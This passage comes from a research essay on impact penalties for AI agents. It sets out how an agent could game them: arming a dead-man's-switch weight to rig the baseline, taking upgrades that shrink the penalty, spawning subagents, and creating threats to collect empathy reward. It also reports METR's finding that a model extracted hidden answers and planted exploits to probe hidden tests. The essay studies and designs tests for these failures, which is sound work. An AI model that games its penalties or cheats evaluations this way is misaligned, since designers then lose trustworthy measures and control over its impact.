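The results depended heavily on λ. In one set of tests on the first task, raising its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the side-effect score from 2.19 to 0.99, but also cut the reward from 30.9 to 12.1. At a final value of 5, the agent earned no reward. A strong enough penalty would stop any agent from acting, but *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that inaction baselines can themselves create an incentive to do nothing in nonlinear environments, and the Game of Life is nonlinear.

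Because the scale was constant, an agent couldn't have weakened the penalty by becoming more capable. It could conceivably have rigged the baseline by creating a pattern that later spread into the green cells, since patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation on an infinite grid. In SafeLife, no cell appears or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so a pattern there stays frozen until the agent walks away. This resembles a dead-man's switch, but it wouldn't make the no-op destructive, because the pattern also stays frozen while the agent pauses.

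The side-effect score compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted, so rigging the penalty's baseline wouldn't improve the score. But a bad score wouldn't show whether the agent had rigged the baseline or the penalty was too weak.

### A world in which gaming would show

A small world could test for both kinds of manipulation. Suppose the vase robot makes ten deliveries, one per round, and the room returns to normal after each. The vase goal covers only the current round. It is worth 10 with all the vases standing and 2 after the robot takes a shortcut by barging past the shelf. The shortcut earns 1, and the harmless detour earns 0.3 because the box arrives late.

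The robot can also arm a weight that will topple the same eight vases at the next no-op. Another option is to accept an upgrade that puts ten more vases in its care for all the rounds but doesn't help with deliveries. The offer expires after the first step, because otherwise Q(s,∅) would already include most of the upgrade's value.

The figures below are total rewards over the ten rounds, with λ at 1 and no discounting.

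| Behaviour | AUP without rollouts | With rollouts | With a frozen scale | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the detour | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Take the shortcut | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Arm, then take the shortcut | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Upgrade, then take the shortcut | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

For example, the upgrade has a penalty of 10/10 = 1 and lowers the penalty for each shortcut from 8/10 to 8/20. Ten shortcuts then earn 10 × 0.6 − 1 = 5.

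Testing a planner with a perfect model would only confirm the arithmetic, because it would choose the best entry in each column. Testing an agent that learns by trial and error would be more informative. If the agent arms the device under the plain formula but stops when the designers add rollouts, it is probably arming the device to lower the penalty. The designers should also run the test with λ at 0, because the penalty can't be the reason if an agent still arms the device there.

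The agent gains more from arming than from upgrading, so a test of the scale needs a version without the weight. If the agent accepts the upgrade under AUP's own scale but refuses it when the scale is frozen, it is exploiting the scale. If it takes the shortcut without preparing, either λ is too low or the agent's estimates of the attainable values are poor.

An agent that always takes the detour would be harder to interpret, since it may never have tried arming the weight before barging. The designers could start some rounds with the weight already armed. If the agent barges in those rounds but never arms the weight itself, it has learned only to exploit a weight that is already armed.

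### Baselines and scales in newer designs

Several recent designs compare actions from the current state, as AUP does, but don't divide by the agent's abilities. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, trained an agent in a grid world with breakable vats, some of which have a person trapped inside. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. The side-effect penalty uses N random auxiliary goals and the stepwise inaction baseline, and counts only losses:

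$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\min\bigl(0,\;Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr)\bigr|$$

A separate empathy term applies the same attainable values to the trapped person's position, and rewards the agent for leaving the person better off than pausing would. In the simplest world, with nobody trapped, 99% of the vats survived, compared with 4% for an agent trained only on the task reward. When someone was in the vat, the agent rescued the person 99.8% of the time, but only 0.3% of the time when it had the penalty without the empathy term.

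The scale is constant, so becoming more capable doesn't lower the agent's penalty. Becoming more capable doesn't raise the penalty either, because gains don't count towards it. Any device at least as destructive as the agent's plan could be used to rig the baseline, but the agent can't build one because it can only move, smash or pause.

In a richer world, the empathy term could give the agent an incentive to create threats. Suppose the agent could hang a weight that would fall on someone if the agent paused. Each step it then spent on something else would leave that person better off than a pause would, so the agent could earn a reward for avoiding a harm it had set up itself.

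The penalty in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also depends on the present situation. It subtracts a multiple of an action's harm rate, measured against a reference action that designers specify or take from a baseline policy. Even if the reference action is fixed, its consequences can change, so an agent could alter the situation beforehand to make the reference action look harmful.

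Overman and Bayati prove their method keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target, even if the sequence of situations is adversarial. The proof assumes the agent becomes safe once λ is high enough, because the agent then always takes the cautious default action. A dead-man's switch breaks this assumption if the default action sets it off, because each accident then raises λ and pushes the agent further toward the default.

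In reported experiments, weaker overseers constrained a deliberately misaligned agent on programming tasks. But these tasks were independent of one another, so the agent couldn't set up the baseline in one task and benefit from it in the next.

### What Nayebi's theorems assume

Nayebi ranks five values for an agent. It should defer to people, preserve access to its off-switch, tell the truth, avoid high impact as measured by a version of AUP, and do its task, in that order. Each value has a weight, and the gaps between the weights are meant to stop a lower-ranked value from outweighing a higher-ranked one.

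The agent may be unsure which state the world is in, so the penalty uses its beliefs. There are k auxiliary scores, each between 0 and 1. Write eᵢ for the value of the i-th score that the agent expects under its current beliefs, and eᵢ′ for the value it expects after the action. The penalty is the average change:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\,|e_i'-e_i|$$

Nayebi defines the no-op in this formula symbolically, as leaving the state exactly as it was, and the agent can't choose it in the single-round game. In effect, the penalty compares the world after the action with the world just before it. The baseline therefore doesn't include a weight falling or a backup robot taking over when the robot pauses. It has the usual drawback that changes the agent didn't cause can add to its penalty. The scale is the number of scores, so the agent can't enlarge it.

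Nayebi's definitions therefore rule out both manipulations by assumption. They also handle subagents by assumption. In the game with several rounds, the agent has an explicit action for creating another agent, and the new agent inherits all five values by definition. This covers a copy the agent launches openly, but it may not cover a robot the agent assembles from parts through ordinary movements, or Armstrong's rolling boulder.

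Under the single-round theorem, an optimal agent always waits for a person's approval, tells the truth and has no measured impact. To prove that it has no measured impact, Nayebi assumes that any message that leads to impact can be replaced with a truthful one that leads to none. This assumption may be hard to satisfy if the approved action does anything useful, because a useful action will often change some of the auxiliary scores.

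The theorem for several rounds also requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible total reward in one round. The margin for low impact can't be larger than α₄, the weight on that value. But M is more than 4α₄, because it includes α₄ and three larger weights. The requirement can therefore hold only if

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{8\alpha_4\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{so}\quad \gamma < \frac{1}{9}$$

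At that discount factor, a reward two steps away is worth little more than 1% of an immediate one. An agent this short-sighted would have almost no reason to use a step to arm a device. Nayebi acknowledges that raising the top weight can't satisfy the corresponding condition for deference once γ reaches 1/2, and suggests clipping the rewards.

The theorems hold when the learned values contain errors, but only if the largest error over all possible histories is within a limit. A small average error isn't enough, because an agent that games its penalty would seek out the histories where the error is largest.

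Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these safety conditions. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but a device with a clock could wait until the check was over before acting.

### Would a trained agent try this?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a trained agent rigging its own baseline or enlarging its own scale. Agents that exploit other measures provide indirect evidence. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

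The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and says the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often models cheat.

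This shows that a current model can find and use flaws in a measure of its performance, as an agent must do to game an impact penalty. But reading a hidden answer helps immediately, whereas arming a device helps only if the agent later does the damage it has prepared for. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark of language-model agents, found that they rarely broke rules to gain an advantage. They did so more often when the shortcut was more useful or when the task couldn't succeed without it, and raising the stakes had less effect. The benchmark found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. If these results carry over to impact penalties, the riskiest case would be a room with no detour, where the agent can't complete its task without gaming the penalty.

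Turner's view of reward has changed since he designed AUP. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, he already doubted that maximizing an objective was the right way to get the alignment properties people want. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward strengthens the patterns of thought that led to it, and that a trained agent needn't adopt reward as its goal. On this view, an agent trained with an impact penalty might never think about the penalty, let alone look for ways to lower it.

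The tricks are still possible. If an agent happens to arm the device and barge, it gets a high score, and training makes it more likely to do the same again, even if lowering the penalty isn't its goal. Turner distinguishes an agent that pursues reward for its own sake from one that finds an unintended way to score well, and he accepts that current models often find such ways. He now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins.

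A note Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to training methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward, without a model of the world. SafeLife used one of these methods, but the planners in the 2019 grid worlds chose actions by calculating the penalized reward. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, cites a broader disagreement from the writer gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

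An agent that learns only by trial and error has to find the trick by accident, which becomes much less likely as the trick takes more steps. If it picks at random from five actions, it has a 1 in 25 chance of arming the device and then barging. If building a subagent took twenty exact steps, the agent would build one about once in a hundred trillion attempts, and it would get no reward for the steps along the way. A planner doesn't need to find the trick by accident. A language model might not either, since it can reason about the penalty in words and may have been trained on Armstrong's posts.
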